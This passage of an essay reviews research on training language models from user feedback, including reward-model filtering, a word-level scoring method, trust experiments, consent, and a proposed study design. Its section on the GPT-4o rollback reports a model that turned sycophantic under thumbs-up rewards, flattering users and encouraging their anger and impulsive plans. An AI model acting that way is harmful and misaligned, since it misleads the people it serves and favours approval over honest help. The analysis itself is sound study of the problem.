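The trained model's answers won 52% of the time, compared with 32.5% before training. But a model trained on rewrites made without the users' complaints won 46.3% of the time, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the complaints. On two standard tests, using the complaints added only about a point to much larger gains.

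The raw logs also helped little without a filter. When Jin and colleagues stopped using reward models to discard poor examples, the gains shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard ones. The filter is meant to remove harmful or inconsistent feedback. It may also remove sincere feedback from people with unusual tastes, although the summary of each user's preferences should reduce that risk. A developer who relies on such a filter still faces the problems of earlier feedback data, because reward models are trained on judgments made under other conditions.

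*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither a reward model nor rewritten answers. The language model goes back over the old answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word, with and without knowing the user's next message. The score for a word is

*A* = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)].

Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that she wanted only one word. Given the complaint, the model might lower the probability of "water" from 20% to 5%. The word's score is then log(0.05/0.20), about −1.4, so training makes it less likely in similar situations. Words with positive scores become more likely.

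The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. One model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five of their measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. The other models did not score lower on the hard questions after training. These results are better than Liu and colleagues', in which training on complaints lowered scores on hard questions every time.

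This method contains an implicit observation model. The researchers show that the total score for an answer reflects how much the user valued it, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets their replies. In practice, the method relies on the language model's own interpretation of the reply instead of those assumptions. If the model learned to interpret replies mostly from text that people wrote for each other, it might mistake ordinary bluntness toward a chatbot for annoyance. The researchers do not test whether this happens.

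In both projects, the logged users had been talking to OpenAI's models, not the ones being trained, which matters if people judge an answer against what they are used to. None of them was in an ongoing exchange with a system that adapted to their complaints. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from a deployed model that learns continually, and they predict that people will give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it. They haven't tested this prediction, which concerns comparison (b), and the additional feedback may not be as honest.

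### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Feedback from use can strongly shape a model, as OpenAI learned after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

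The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

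The episode shows that such signals are powerful, but it isn't evidence that users exaggerated. OpenAI did not compare ratings from people who knew the thumbs trained the model with ratings from people who didn't. Sincere approval would have been enough to produce the same result, since someone who enjoys a compliment and presses thumbs-up is reporting her reaction accurately.

The ratings came from ordinary ChatGPT users, so the trouble didn't come from an artificial setting. Matching the conditions of use makes a signal more likely to mean the same thing in training and in use, but it doesn't make the signal a good measure of what the developer wants. OpenAI's tests had the same weakness, because it tried the update on a small number of users and measured success partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI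 went ahead with the update because users responded positively.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For example, it could ask some users a week later whether the advice had been any good. It could also use their answers as labels to check how well a thumbs-up predicts good advice.

### Opinions that change when people give feedback

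Asking people for feedback can change what they think of the system. In the 2020 experiment with photographs, 153 people reviewed 90 images in three rounds. Some only said whether the boxes were right, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. Others also corrected the boxes, and believed the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, though it never did.

The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Both differences were a little under half a standard deviation, and they appeared whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them. But the people who made corrections were also the ones who believed that the system learned, so either the correcting or the belief could have caused the differences.

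The first of three further experiments in the 2026 paper separates the two explanations. Its 107 participants saw a system that was right 80% of the time. Some corrected the boxes and some didn't, and within each group the researchers told only some people that the system was learning. This message had no detectable effect on any measure. People who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. Two of the four groups consisted of participants from 2020, so the experiment isn't an independent replication.

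This is close to a clean test of comparison (b), because the system behaved identically and only its description changed. However, the researchers measured what people thought of the system, not how they expressed those opinions. Saying whether a box contains a face also leaves little room for courtesy or exaggeration. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

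The other two experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used a program that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each label. Some participants only reviewed its output, some corrected its labels and rated its words, and some also chose better words. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In both experiments, participants thought the program improved between the first round and the last, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. Participants in the photograph experiment thought the program got worse, although its accuracy was also constant.

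Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an obvious error feels to people like cleaning up after a faulty machine, while choosing words feels like teaching it their own view. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in more than how subjective they were, because the program that labelled passages also explained its decisions and the one that marked faces did not. All the experiments also required feedback, whereas most real systems let people ignore the request.

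The evidence that giving feedback lowers people's opinion of a system is mixed. A developer who collects both corrections and ratings could easily guard against this effect by getting some ratings from people who haven't corrected anything. Changes in ratings over time call for more caution, because ratings can drift up or down while the system stays the same. A trend in them needs checking against an independent measure of quality.

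### A match that expires

Even data from ordinary use can go out of date, because users may find out that a signal trains the system and change how they use it. Suppose the kitchen company has corrected for lost courtesy, so its robot now treats any score above −1 as satisfaction. A newspaper then reports that employees review the robot's videos, and half of the users become as courteous as people in the test kitchen, with average scores of +2 when satisfied and −2 when dissatisfied. The correction now makes the robot mistake more dissatisfied people for satisfied ones, the opposite of the error it was meant to fix. The robot is right about only 84.1% of the dissatisfied people in that half, and overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 95%.

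The company would have to repeat its small labelled sample from time to time, and unlabelled scores can help it decide when. A sudden change in their average is a good reason to repeat the sample, though the average can't show whether people's opinions or their manners have changed.

It would also help to store, with each feedback signal, what the user had been told by then. A record that she accepted the terms is not enough, since most people in the experiments on consent notices agreed without reading the details. Whether she opened the explanation is a better clue to what she believed.

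### Withheld purpose and informed consent

Researchers who withhold the purpose of a recording can observe people who aren't trying to teach. But people can't properly consent to a use they haven't been told about. Cui and colleagues warn that others could use their technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then infer their views on sensitive subjects or make the messages more persuasive.

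They compromised by getting participants' consent before the recording and debriefing them afterwards. A stricter version would let people withdraw their recordings after hearing the full explanation. This could bias the data, because the people who withdraw may also be the ones who react differently to machines, so researchers should report how many did. Once people have learned what the first recording was for, they also can't return as uninformed participants, and they may tell their friends.

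That arrangement doesn't suit a product that people use for years, because the company has to explain at the start what it will learn from. If users will know that their faces train the robot, the best training data come from people who also know it, so explaining this conflicts less with collecting good data than it may seem to. Withholding the purpose gives a closer match only if the finished product won't tell its users either, which is a poor reason to withhold it. Researchers have a better reason, because they can't measure how knowing changes people's reactions without some people who don't know.

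### An experiment to separate the three comparisons

A single experiment could measure how people's feedback changes when their partner is a machine, when it can learn, and when they know which signals it learns from. Each participant would watch a partner sort objects for recycling on a screen, and would win money for each of the partner's correct choices and lose money for each mistake. Everyone would see the same recorded session, sit in front of a camera, rate the partner at intervals, be able to type comments, and expect to work with the same partner for money a week later.

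The researchers would vary only the description of the partner, using six groups. They would tell participants that the partner was either a person in another room or a machine, and that before the next session it would learn nothing, learn from the participant's ratings, or learn from both the ratings and a video of her face. They would film everyone the same way, but tell participants whose faces supposedly didn't count that only the researchers would see the video. Unlike the museum visitors who trained a program to play Mario, participants wouldn't be told which expressions to make. Because participants would expect the partner to learn only between sessions, they wouldn't see a lack of improvement on the screen as a refusal to learn.

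| Comparison | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| (a) Person or machine | A person who learns from nothing; a machine that learns from nothing |
| (b) Fixed or learning machine | A machine that learns from nothing; a machine that learns from ratings |
| (c) Channel unknown or known | A machine that learns from ratings; a machine that learns from ratings and faces |

The groups told their partner is a human who learns would show whether any of these effects are specific to machines. If people frown harder for a machine that learns from faces, they may do the same for a human trainee who will watch the video.

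The researchers would also need to know what participants really thought of the partner's performance. They could ask participants to estimate in private how many objects the partner had sorted correctly, and pay them more for closer estimates. Participants would then have no reason to be polite or strategic. The researchers would ask separately whether participants believed that the partner was a person, that it would learn, and that it would learn from their faces.

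Researchers can analyse the expressions as in the kitchen example, calculating *m* and *h* for each group from its average score after a gain and its average score after a loss. Exaggeration would increase *h*, and courtesy would increase *m*. Shorter, less detailed comments would indicate simplification. Ratings that contradicted a participant's private estimate would suggest strategic feedback, especially if they appeared only when the partner learned from ratings.

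With about 100 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. It would need about 200 per group, or 1,200 in all, to test whether the effect of learning differs by that much between human and machine partners. Because the human partner would be fictional, the researchers would have to debrief everyone and allow them to withdraw.

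The researchers could also train a program on the faces of people who thought only their ratings counted, then test it on people who knew their faces counted too. The drop in accuracy would show how much a developer loses by training on uninformed people and selling to informed ones. Adjusting *m* and *h* with about 20 labelled users from the informed group would show how much of that loss is easy to recover.
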